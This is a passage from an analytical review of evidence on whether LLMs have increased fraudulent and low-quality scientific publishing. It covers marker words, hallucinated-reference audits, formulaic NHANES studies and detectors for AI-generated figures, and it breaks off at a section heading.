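Small corrections don't explain the mixture estimates, though. When Liang and colleagues had an LLM proofread abstracts, their estimate rose by only about one point. The method mainly detects heavier rewriting, or paragraphs an LLM has written from notes. Many authors don't disclose such help. The team read 200 computer science preprints from February 2024 and found only two that disclosed using an LLM for the writing. But undisclosed AI writing isn't fraud if the research is real.

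The overall share of LLM-assisted papers is weak evidence about paper mills, as a rough calculation shows. If mills produced 10% of biomedical papers in 2025, the share Scancar and colleagues assumed for cancer research, and used an LLM for every one, their papers would make up only 13% of LLM-assisted papers. If the mills had stopped using LLMs, the LLM-assisted share of all biomedical papers could still have been 67%, instead of 77%. The rise in marker words since 2022 is therefore compatible with more fraud, less fraud or no change.

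The spread of LLM writing has also made it harder to test the volume claim by looking for extra fakes among papers with traces of such writing. In 2023, when few papers had these traces, comparing marked and unmarked papers might have worked. By late 2025, few unmarked biomedical papers were left. Looking at particular sections doesn't help much either. A fake paper needs an invented methods section, but Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that more than half of all papers from December 2025 had LLM-assisted text in that section.

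### Marker words in retracted papers

Kousha and Thelwall made the most direct comparison of marker words in retracted and published papers. They searched titles and abstracts in Scopus for 12 marker words and their variants. At least one appeared in 262 of 1,657 retracted papers from 2024 (15.8%), compared with 245,741 of about 3.04 million published papers (8.1%).

They call this a "hypothesis-generating observation", not evidence that LLM use leads to retraction. Retractions are uncommon, and the retracted papers may have had many faults unrelated to how they were written. Retracted papers may also come disproportionately from countries, fields or publishers where LLM use is high for other reasons. Suppose marker words appear in 20% of abstracts from one group of countries and 5% from another, whether or not the research is sound. If the first group wrote 20% of all published papers but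 70% of the retracted ones, marker words would appear in 8% of published papers and 15.5% of retracted ones. This nearly matches the observed difference, even though the example assumes no link between LLMs and fraud. A fair test would compare retracted papers with sound ones from the same country, field, journal and year.

Gray's follow-up overstates this evidence. It lists the result among signs of "systematic quality issues" with LLM-assisted work and says that such papers are more likely to be retracted, perhaps at almost twice the rate. The retraction rates do differ by roughly that much, but that doesn't show that LLM use contributed to the difference.

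Even if the link were real, it would be of little use for finding fakes. Journals have retracted 262 of the 245,741 published papers with a marker word, or about one in 940. They will certainly retract more papers from 2024, but an editor who investigated every abstract containing "delve" or "pivotal" would spend nearly all their time on papers that nobody has found a reason to retract.

### More papers from the same authors

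If LLMs let people write faster, the number of papers should grow even without fraud. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025). They collected 2.1 million preprints posted from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). To find LLM-assisted abstracts, they used a version of the mixture approach, with older abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5 as the examples. They counted authors as LLM users from their first abstract that passed a threshold, then compared their output before and after that point with that of similar authors who had not started using LLMs.

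Output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The increase was larger for authors who were probably not native English speakers. It ranged from 43% on arXiv to 89% on bioRxiv for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

These figures may exaggerate the effect. An author who posts many papers in a short time has more chances to have one flagged, so the supposed start of LLM use will tend to fall in a productive period even if the LLM made no difference. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the timing may depend on productivity and that they haven't proved cause and effect. They also analyzed only abstracts and couldn't tell which co-author had used the LLM. Still, the increase was larger among people writing in a second language, as one would expect if writing had been slowing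 them down.

This bears on the volume claim. Faster writing seems to help ordinary researchers produce more papers, but it may do little for paper mills if, as Richardson's account implies, writing never limited their output. If honest output grows quickly, the number of fake papers can rise while their share of the literature stays the same.

The study also found that more complex prose made a preprint more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if it was written without an LLM, but less likely if it was LLM-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. These scores are useful support because publication by June 2024 is a crude measure of quality for preprints that were at most 18 months old. Polished writing used to be a weak sign that authors had taken care, and editors short of time may have relied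 on it, but it could now mislead them. This gives some support to the detection claim, although it concerns weak research rather than fraud, and reviewers evidently still noticed the weakness. It also adds to the work of peer review, which the defence claim predicted would be overwhelmed, but the extra submissions need not be fake.

### When authors avoid the words

Marker words are best at detecting machine-assisted writing while authors don't know about them. Geng and Trotta found that "delve" became rarer in abstracts after early 2024, while the less conspicuous "significant" kept becoming more common. Thelwall and Kousha found the same split in full texts in 2025, when 30 of the 80 words they studied became rarer.

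| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.1% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| underscore | 0.7% | 11.7% | 21.0% |
| enhance | 29.2% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

LLM use would appear to have fallen by more than half in 2025 if measured by "delves" alone, but to have nearly doubled if measured by "underscore". Researchers therefore have to keep updating their lists of marker words, but a list chosen because its words are still rising will tend to show a rise.

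Authors may be deleting the famous words or telling the LLM to avoid them, but newer models may also use them less. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, found that differences between models change the pattern of words over time. They also identified less noticeable signs, such as more titles with "beyond" and "via" and fewer uses of "the" and "of" in abstracts. Words that LLMs underuse may last longer as markers because, as Gray points out, an author can easily replace "delve", but it is harder to add missing words naturally.

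Avoiding marker words isn't a sign of fraud. Liang and colleagues cite research in which peer reviewers took words like "delve" as a hint that the author was not a native English speaker, which gives honest authors a reason to remove them. Paper mills also have a reason, because they need to get past publishers' checks. Nobody has measured which group removes more of these words, so even a reliable difference between fake and genuine papers could disappear or reverse within a year.

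## Checking for references to papers that do not exist

A fabricated reference is a clearer sign of trouble than a marker word, because anyone can look for the cited work and no careful author would cite something that doesn't exist. LLMs readily invent references, as ChatGPT did in the fake clinical trial by Májovský and colleagues.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), describes one such reference to the work of Guillaume Cabanac, who helped discover tortured phrases. Google Scholar notified him that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. The cited title resembled that of his 2021 preprint on tortured phrases, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI (the identifier that should lead to a publication) did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors said that an LLM had suggested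 the reference and that it was included by accident during drafting. The journal corrected it in March 2026. Many hallucinated references mix real and invented details in this way, such as real researchers who have published together, a real journal and a plausible volume number, so a reviewer who skims the list sees nothing odd.

### The Lancet audit

In May 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers as a letter to *The Lancet*. Their system checked references against databases and used an LLM to separate invented works from real ones cited sloppily, for instance with a shortened title. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), they found 4,406 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. One in 2,828 papers had at least one fabricated reference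 in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The size of the rise depends on what one counts, though news reports usually describe it as twelvefold. The share of affected papers grew about tenfold (2,828 / 277). The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers grew roughly fourteenfold, from about 4 to 56.9, according to 林's interview with Topaz in *AI催生生物医学科研危机* (2026). The average affected paper therefore had slightly more fabricated references in 2026 than in 2023, but still fewer than two.

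Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem, and that the final system was 91% accurate. That figure must apply only to references the system had already flagged, because a 9% error rate across all 97.1 million references would have produced nearly nine million mistakes. If 9% of the 4,406 apparent fakes were real works, about 4,000 fakes would remain, and the trend would look much the same. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces medical reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too few details of the method, which the team had validated on only 500 records.

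### An estimate from 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a method that does not require deciding whether any particular reference is fake. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles. Their method has four steps:

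1. Search for each cited title in two large databases of scholarly works, allowing for small differences in spelling.
2. Have an LLM remove references to news stories, reports and other non-academic sources, and correct titles that the software had extracted wrongly. Then search again.
3. Look for the remaining titles on Google Scholar. After this step, any title still missing counts as unmatched.
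4. Compare the unmatched share each month with the share in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and treat the excess as hallucinated.

The last step is needed because some real works are missing from every database. If 0.5% of references were unmatched in November 2022 and 0.8% in August 2025, the estimated hallucination rate would be 0.3% of all references. Only 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%, of the unmatched references would be hallucinations, so an editor who accused every author with an unmatched reference would usually be wrong. To check the method, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each source. Zhao, Wang and colleagues report in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* that the share of fakes the students found broadly agreed with the calculation.

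| Source | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for 2025 as a whole is 146,932. This is partly a projection, because the data end in August and the team extrapolated exponential growth to December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team examined only one paper in ten.

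Zhao and colleagues think the true number is probably higher, because their matching is lenient and tests only titles. Their estimate could instead be too high, mainly because authors may have started citing more real works that the databases don't cover. The team reduced this risk by comparing references to the same journals over time, and the hand checks are also evidence against such an error.

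Two other results suggest that LLMs caused most of the excess. Hallucinated references were more common in arXiv fields with more LLM-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with more of it. The authors named in hallucinated references were also 22% less likely to match any real researcher, whereas a reference with a misspelled title would normally still name real authors.

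### Nature's hand-checked sample

For the *Nature* feature, Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells software for checking references. Grounded AI randomly sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers per month from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. The sample covered all subjects and included book chapters and conference papers. Software ranked the publications by how suspicious their references looked, and *Nature*'s journalists checked the top 100 by hand.

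Sixty-five of them cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. Another 22 had been flagged wrongly, and 13 remained unclear, partly because they cited regional journals in other languages. Naddaf and Quill estimated that if 65 in 4,000 is typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications from 2025 have the same problem.

With 65 cases in 4,000, the estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 2.0%, or 86,000 to 141,000 publications. The sample covered only five large publishers, which have more money for checking than small ones do. The 65 cases are also a minimum for the sample, because the software had flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand.

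### Why the audits disagree

*Nature*'s rate is one affected publication in 62, while the Lancet rate for the same year is one in 458. At the Lancet rate, *Nature*'s sample of 4,000 should have contained about nine affected publications. It contained 65, a difference too large for chance to explain.

The Lancet audit covered only biomedical papers, while *Nature*'s sample included fields such as computer science, where authors use LLMs heavily. Naddaf and Quill cite an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three computer science conferences, in which 2.6% of the 2025 papers had potentially hallucinated references, up from about 0.3% a year earlier.

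But the difference in subject can't be the main reason, because Zhao and colleagues also studied biomedical papers and got a result close to *Nature*'s. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 1.43 percentage points, or one paper in 70. Zhao's team estimated 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025 alone, nearly twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years of papers.

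A likelier reason is that the teams checked different kinds of references. The papers in the Lancet audit had about 125 million references, of which the team could check 97.1 million. A reader commented below the Retraction Watch article that the rest lacked a working identifier, such as a DOI. Hallucinated references should be especially common among those, since an invented paper has no real DOI. The reader describes a 2025 materials science article with at least nine apparently fake references whose DOIs led nowhere, including one attributed to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

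The 22% of references that the team left out could explain the whole gap only if they contained all the fake references in about 86% of affected papers (1 − 62/458). That share is high but possible, and nobody has published a check of those references.

| Audit | Papers | References checked | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical | Those the team could verify, about 78% | 1 in 458 (2025) |
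| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central sample | Academic works with a title | At least 1 in 70 above the level before LLMs |
| *Nature* and Grounded AI | All fields, five publishers | All, then a hand check of the 100 worst papers | 1 in 62 (2025) |

*Nature*'s count also has a bias. Some of the 65 publications may contain mistakes that people would have made without an LLM, and *Nature* did not subtract these errors as Zhao and colleagues did. Between 1% and 2% is a reasonable estimate for journal papers from 2025. The Lancet figures are more useful for the trend than for the level.

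### Why the rise came in mid-2024

Topaz's team and Zhao's team both found that the steepest increase in references to nonexistent papers began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Slow publication can't be the main reason for the delay, because preprints appear within days of submission and show it too.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that people at first mostly used LLMs to improve their prose, and that references became a problem when the tools began to search the web and assemble literature reviews. The number of people writing with LLMs was also still growing fast, which may explain part of the steeper rise.

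The models were inventing fewer references during this time. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which 55% of the works ChatGPT cited were fake. In a later test of GPT-4o, reported by Naddaf and Quill, nearly 20% were. But a tool that is usually right can do more damage than one that is usually wrong, because users stop noticing its mistakes. If 55% of the references are fake, an author who looks up three of them has a 91% chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.45³). At 20%, the chance is only 49%. An author who finds a fake will probably stop trusting the tool, while one who finds none may well keep the whole list. Three is an illustrative number, since nobody has measured how many references authors check.

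A chatbot can add fake references even when an author hasn't asked for any. Topaz told 林 that he began the audit after using a chatbot to polish a commentary. He knew about hallucinations and checked every reference, but he missed a fake one that the chatbot had added. A journal editor caught it.

### Fake references older than ChatGPT

People cited papers that didn't exist long before they had LLMs. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traces one such paper, on education, that had 43 citations on Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021. Tay, a librarian, cautions that these came from very poor sources and that the dates may be wrong, but he thinks at least some were human errors. An author may misremember a title or merge two similar papers into one, and others then copy the reference without looking it up. A 2003 study he cites estimated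 that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it.

Google Scholar makes this worse because, when it finds a reference that matches no document, it may create an entry for the missing work, marked "[CITATION]". The entry collects citations, and later authors who see it may believe the work exists. Their citations can in turn mislead LLMs. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the nonexistent paper, it replied that the paper was real and pointed to a web page that merely cited it. A model that searches the web can therefore still be misled by fake references, although tools that search only curated databases avoid most of them.

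Zhao and colleagues measured the rise above the 2022 level, so these older fakes hardly affect the trend they found. But they accepted a title as real if at least three other works had cited it, so their method would have counted the paper that Tay traced as real.

### Carelessness or fraud?

A fabricated reference counts as fraud, rather than careless AI use, only if someone invented it deliberately or knowingly left it in. In 91% of the affected papers in Topaz's audit, only one or two references were fake, and he told Retraction Watch that many of these were probably honest mistakes.

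Zhao and colleagues tested whether a few authors with mostly invented reference lists could explain the rise, and concluded that they could not. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched grew by only 0.018 percentage points, compared with 1.43 points for papers with up to a tenth unmatched. On SSRN, the corresponding increases were 2.0 and 7.4 points, so heavily affected papers make up a noticeable part of the problem there.

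This is good evidence that fake references are widespread, but it doesn't show that the papers are honest. A paper mill that uses an LLM might also leave only one or two fakes among 50 references. The authors' publication records are also ambiguous. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers were affected had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than their counterparts on similar papers, but by 2025 they had largely caught up. Zhao and colleagues think LLMs have made inexperienced or sloppy researchers more productive, but people who buy authorships would have the same publication record. Topaz said that cases were concentrated among large open-access publishers, where others have found many mill papers, but he would not name the publishers.

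Some cases are hard to classify even after an inquiry. A librarian at an English hospital found that 12 of the 14 references in a Springer Nature article about bowel surgery and mental health did not exist. The author told Retraction Watch that she had used AI while drafting and had accidentally submitted the wrong version. She then supplied a new list of 21 references, but the reporters could verify only four. A third list appeared to be entirely real. She left the article's claims unchanged each time. Her explanation may be true, but no one can tell from the reference list whether the claims ever had sources.

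Experts disagree about what journals should do with such papers. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading medical journals, argued in *The Lancet* that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted. They wrote that authors take responsibility for the entire paper and that retractions would make others check more carefully. David Resnik, an ethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, and Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University argue that the response should depend on how the paper uses the reference. In a March 2026 article summarised by Naddaf and Quill, they propose treating fake references as misconduct when the references serve as data that directly support the findings, as in a literature review or a study of citations. Under their proposal, a fake reference in the background section of a laboratory study would need a public correction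 but would not by itself be misconduct.

Resnik and Hosseini's rule fits the definition of fraud better, but it doesn't settle the question of intent. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct has to involve intent and that universities, not journals, must judge it. The rule would also apply to many papers, because Topaz's team found that review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other types of paper.

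Topaz suggests correcting most of the publications with invented references and retracting those whose conclusions depend on the fakes. This seems more realistic than retracting all 110,000 publications in *Nature*'s estimate, which would take about 18 years at the 2025 pace of roughly 6,000 retractions a year. The case for retracting them all is that an invented reference proves nobody read the source. But journals did not retract papers for citing unread sources before LLMs, even though the practice was common if the 2003 estimate is anywhere near right.

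Fabricated references are therefore of limited use as a measure of fraud. Suppose that every paper with three or more of them is fraudulent. Those papers are 9% of affected papers in the Lancet data. If 1.6% of all papers are affected, as in *Nature*'s sample, they make up about 0.15% of the literature, far below Day's estimate of up to 2% for mill papers in 2022. The tenfold rise in affected papers is strong evidence of careless AI use, but it is little help in judging the volume claim.

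### What moderators and journals let through

Fabricated references also show how closely anyone checks a paper before it appears. Volunteer moderators at arXiv screen submissions but don't do full peer review. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the hallucinated references submitted to arXiv got through. They also obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected, and found a hallucination rate 4.5 times as high as in accepted ones. But the moderators don't systematically check reference lists, and probably rejected most of the rejected papers for other faults.

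To check journals, the team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions. An estimated 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there after peer review and editing. Journals therefore rarely remove fake references from the papers they publish, but the 85.3% leaves out any papers they rejected because of fake references. Only 3,992 of the 9,245 preprints with an unmatched reference had been published anywhere by December 2025. Publishers' screening suggests that they do stop many papers with fake references, since Grounded AI reports about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers.

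Neither percentage has an equivalent from before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether the defence claim is true. Reviewers have always tended to judge a paper's methods and arguments without looking up every source.

Journals have also done little after publication. By February 2026, more than 98% of the affected papers in the Lancet audit had received no correction, retraction or other notice. The figure is less bad than it sounds, because many of the papers were recent and retractions often take more than a year. The papers from 2026 had been out for seven weeks at most.

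### Are hallucinated references disappearing?

On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch headed its weekly list of links "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". Some evidence supports this. Queen and Zou, at Stanford University, repeated well-known tests of LLMs on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations when given the same requests that had produced 55% fake citations in 2023, though some other recent models still did. In a commentary on their work, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes the rate of fake citations for the best current models as at or near zero.

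The wording of a request can still matter. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot write 36 academic-style documents. The models produced more invalid or inconsistent references when the requests had stricter citation requirements. Those models are older than the best ones Queen and Zou tested, so the result may already be out of date, but many researchers use older or free models.

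Models had improved, but the rate of nonexistent references was still rising when the two large audits ended, in August 2025 for Zhao's and February 2026 for Topaz's. Neither audit covers papers written with the models of late 2026. Because journals take months to publish, any improvement should appear first in preprints. Repeating Zhao's method on arXiv papers from late 2026 would show whether the excess over the November 2022 level has shrunk.

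Fake references already in print will remain unless journals correct them, and authors and search tools can keep copying them. A model that cites only real works may still cite them for claims they don't support. Hosseini considers such inaccurate citations a bigger problem than fake ones, and told Retraction Watch that researchers are far from being able to detect them.

If fabricated references disappear, fraud won't necessarily have declined. Paper mills will use the better models too, and investigators will lose a clue that anyone with a search engine can check. Losing that clue would give some support to the detection claim, although most papers never contained one.

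## Checking for invented data, generated images and mass-produced analyses

One of the four forecasts was that AI would produce convincing invented data and images as well as text. This forecast is the hardest to check because few people outside a research team ever see the data behind a paper. The best-documented change since 2022 involves papers that use real data.

### Hundreds of papers from one health survey

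Every two years, staff of the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interview and examine about 10,000 people, and anyone can download the results. The latest round has more than 700 variables. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) identified 341 papers that each linked one of these variables, such as vitamin D in the blood, to one health problem, such as depression. An author who has written one such paper can produce another by changing the variable or the health problem.

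| Year of publication | Single-factor NHANES papers |
|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | 25 (3.6 a year) |
| 2021 | 11 |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

The first two rows follow from the team's breakdown by country, which also shows that authors based in China wrote 2 of the 25 papers up to 2020 and 292 of the 316 since then.

LLMs can't have started the rise, because the number of papers tripled from 11 in 2021 to 33 in 2022, and authors wrote nearly all the 2022 papers before ChatGPT came out. The number then grew by a factor of 2.5 in 2023 and about 3 in 2024, if papers kept appearing at the same pace after 9 October, so growth was no faster after ChatGPT than before. LLMs may still have kept the growth going, since 11 and 33 papers are weak evidence of a trend and growth that fast usually slows down soon.

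Suchak and colleagues infer AI involvement from the template, the speed of the growth and the free software that loads NHANES data straight into analysis programs. They use "AI-assisted" broadly, to include machine learning and automated analysis. They think authors were "potentially" using generative AI for the text. They did not test the papers for LLM writing or attribute any of them to a paper mill.

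AI can do this kind of work. In *Fake papers, flawed research and AI* (Kovac, 2026), Adrian Barnett, who studies research integrity at Queensland University of Technology, said that he and a colleague had used it to write a paper in half an hour. They judged the paper good enough to publish, but didn't say that a journal had accepted it.

### Links that may be due to chance

Depression was the most studied illness, with 28 papers. Each reported a link with a p-value below 0.05, which means that if there were no real link, chance would produce an apparent one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. But researchers who test 100 variables unrelated to depression can expect to find about five such links by chance.

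Suchak and colleagues therefore treated the 28 papers as one large study and applied a standard correction, the Benjamini–Yekutieli method:

1. Rank the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank k with 0.05 × k / (m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)).
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is below this limit, and keep that result and all those ranked above it in strength.

With 28 results, the sum in brackets is about 3.93. The 13th-smallest p-value, for inflammatory bowel disease, was 0.002, below its limit of 0.0059, so it passed. The next two were both 0.008, above the limit of 0.0068 for rank 15. None of the weaker results passed either, so 13 of the 28 remained.

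The result depends heavily on which correction is used. The milder and more common Benjamini–Hochberg method leaves out the sum in brackets. All 28 links would then remain significant, because the largest p-value would only have to be below 0.05, and it was. But both methods assume that researchers tested only the 28 links they published. If they tested hundreds and published the ones that worked, even 13 significant links may be too many. The correction casts doubt on many of the links but can't identify which ones are false.

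Some authors also used only part of the data. Of 14 papers about one index of inflammation, ten left out available years. Two of the 14 linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although the survey had data for 1999–2020. Authors who try several periods and report the best one will find more false links. Suchak and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had done so, but few authors explained their choice of years.

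Such papers can mislead. For example, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found three simple NHANES papers that linked low vitamin D to depression. In a more careful analysis of the same survey, the link disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and access to food. The three simple papers had 30 citations in total, compared with two for the more careful analysis.

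### The same paper several times over

Maupin and colleagues also searched for NHANES papers that duplicated one another by linking the same variable to the same illness in the same population. They found 411 such papers from January 2021 to July 2025. The annual count rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers doubled. Six papers in one year linked the same diet and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease. On 29 occasions, *Frontiers in Nutrition* published a paper on a pairing of variable and illness that it had already covered.

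A paper mill that sold one analysis to several customers would produce duplicates like these, but so would many people using the same template independently. The more people use a template, the more often two of them will choose the same pair of variables. Many of the duplicates reached journals at almost the same time, so their authors could not have copied a published paper, though a mill could have supplied them all. Maupin and colleagues showed that papers rewritten by an LLM can pass a standard plagiarism check, but they acknowledge that they can't tell from their figures how the 411 papers came about.

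### Nine datasets above their trend

*Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) is the widest study of the problem, covering 36 health datasets, including NHANES. Its method is close to the test that the volume claim needs. For each dataset, the team counted the papers that mentioned it in the title or abstract, used the 2014–2022 counts to forecast those for 2023–2025, and checked whether the 2025 count was above the forecast's 95% range. Matt Spick of the University of Surrey worked on all three studies, so they are not independent.

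Five datasets had too little usable history for a forecast. Nine of the other 31 exceeded their forecast range, compared with about one expected by chance. Papers using these nine rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than forecast. The table lists the six for which Spick and colleagues say when the growth accelerated.

| Dataset | Contents | Papers in 2025 compared with 2022 | Main acceleration |
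|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES | US health survey | 2.4 times | 2023 |
| Global Burden of Disease | Worldwide estimates of illness and death | 3.2 times | 2023 |
| FinnGen | Finnish genetic and health data | 5.5 times | 2023 |
| FAERS | Reports of drug side effects | 5.6 times | 2024 |
| TriNetX | Patients' medical records | 8.0 times | 2025 |
| CDC WONDER | US public health statistics | 17.4 times | 2025 |

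Titles also became more alike. The share of CDC WONDER papers with "trends" in the title rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. As a control, the team counted papers on genomics, a field that adopted strict rules after its own wave of false discoveries. The number of those papers grew only 1.4-fold, and their titles hardly changed. Genomics researchers can use LLMs too, so access to an LLM does not by itself cause a surge. A surge also seems to require an easily available dataset and a simple template.

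The different starting dates also suggest that templates spread from one dataset to the next. If ChatGPT had been the only cause, use of all the datasets should have risen at about the same time. However, LLMs were getting much better at writing analysis code during these years, which could explain why use of the more difficult datasets rose later.

This is the strongest evidence so far for growth beyond the no-AI trend. On the fastest version of that trend, suspected mill papers would have quadrupled in three years. Papers based on the nine datasets only tripled, but many of them are ordinary research. If ordinary research grew by about half, as forecast, formulaic papers more than quadrupled, unless they already made up over 60% of the 2022 total. That seems unlikely, since their surge had barely begun by then.

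Some of the growth may be legitimate, because UK Biobank, another of the nine datasets, released new data during this period. The team also chose these datasets because papers using them had surged, so the results don't show whether fraud increased elsewhere. The number of cancer papers that Scancar and colleagues flagged as resembling mill products fell slightly in 2023 and 2024. If mills moved from fake laboratory studies to public datasets, Spick's figures would rise even if the mills' total output had not grown.

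### Meaningless or fraudulent?

By autumn 2026, complaints about AI and medical research had become common. The headline of Retraction Watch's weekly list of links on 3 October included "AI flooding medical journals with ‘meaningless’ research". In Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026), Anna Wexler, a journal editor at the University of Pennsylvania, said it was "a little bit depressing and disheartening" that colleagues were submitting AI-written articles. The Stanford professor John Ioannidis goes further in IAI TV's *John Ioannidis*, an interview whose title refers to AI generating "false, fraudulent and fake" medical research. He cites an estimate that 5.8% of biomedical papers published in 2023 were entirely fake. But many of those papers were written before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, so the estimate is weak evidence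 about AI.

A pointless but correct analysis of real NHANES data is not fraud unless a paper mill sold the authorship. Someone who tests hundreds of pairs of variables and presents the one that worked as their original hypothesis has misled readers, though most people would call this bad practice rather than inventing data. The honest paper, the sold one and the misleading one could look identical to a reader.

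Researchers who study these papers therefore tend to describe them cautiously. In *More science friction for less science fiction*, a commentary on the first NHANES study, Byrne and Stender (2025) call the papers formulaic and low-value. In *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*, Rudan, Song and colleagues (2025) ask whether extracts from the Global Burden of Disease study's published tables count as original work. Spick and colleagues suspect paper mills but acknowledge that, from the outside, they can't tell a mill's output from that of many individuals using LLMs.

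The share of fraud probably varies between datasets. The number of papers that used CDC WONDER and had a senior author in Pakistan rose from 1 in 2022 to 553 in 2025. That is hard to explain without some kind of organised production, though not necessarily one that sells authorships. Most of the growth in TriNetX papers came from the United States, and Spick and colleagues link it to medical schools and conferences, which looks more like ordinary pressure to publish. The 11,577 extra papers therefore can't all be assumed to be fake. Even if they were, they would make up about one in 600 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications from 2025.

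Worthless papers can still harm patients. FAERS collects voluntary reports, so it can't show how common a side effect is or whether a drug caused it. A paper that ignores this may frighten patients away from a useful medicine or falsely reassure them about a risky one.

For a mill whose customers only need a publication, real data from these datasets may be both easier to use and safer than invented data. Mainous (2025), in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*, points out that a respected public dataset gives a paper "instant credibility", which faked data or manipulated images do not. No forensic check will find invented patients in NHANES, because there are none. Early forecasters overlooked this and assumed that mills would want AI to invent data.

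### AI-generated figures

Public health data can't replace the images in a laboratory study, so generated images remain a concern there. Some AI-generated figures have been published. The best known appeared in *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology*, which later retracted it, and Kovac describes it as a standard example of the errors that generative AI makes. It was an illustration, like the picture of the merged syringe and inhaler in the drug delivery paper. A bad illustration shows that nobody checked the paper properly, but it isn't false evidence for a result. The claim about data concerns images that are evidence, such as microscope photographs and western blots, in which dark bands show the proteins in a sample.

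Software is currently poor at recognising generated blots. *GAN-Blot* (2026) describes a collection of synthetic blots made for testing detectors. Six publicly available detectors, mostly developed for ordinary photographs or faces, did badly on this collection, and their false-alarm rates on genuine blots were erratic. The researchers then submitted one figure's worth of images to two paid services with detectors designed for blots, and neither flagged any of them.

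*SciFigDetect* (2026) reports a similar failure with scientific figures more generally. Its test set pairs figures from open-access papers with AI-generated ones that imitate their layout and labels. Existing detectors "fail dramatically" unless they were first trained on such figures.

Both results support the detection claim for software, but with limits. Detectors often miss images from generators they weren't trained on, though the detectors' developers can retrain them once examples exist. The trial of the two paid services was small, and a complete test would also include blots faked by hand.

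Even a retrained detector would flag some real blots as generated, and if generated blots are rare, most of those it flags could be real. The same problem applies to detecting abstracts written by ChatGPT. An editor could use such a detector to decide which authors to ask for the original photographs, but not to reject papers.

Researchers made the images in both collections for these tests, so neither collection shows how many generated blots journals have published. Cases like those Elisabeth Bik suspected before ChatGPT's release are hard to confirm because a generated blot has no duplicate for investigators to find.

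### Data that nobody can trace

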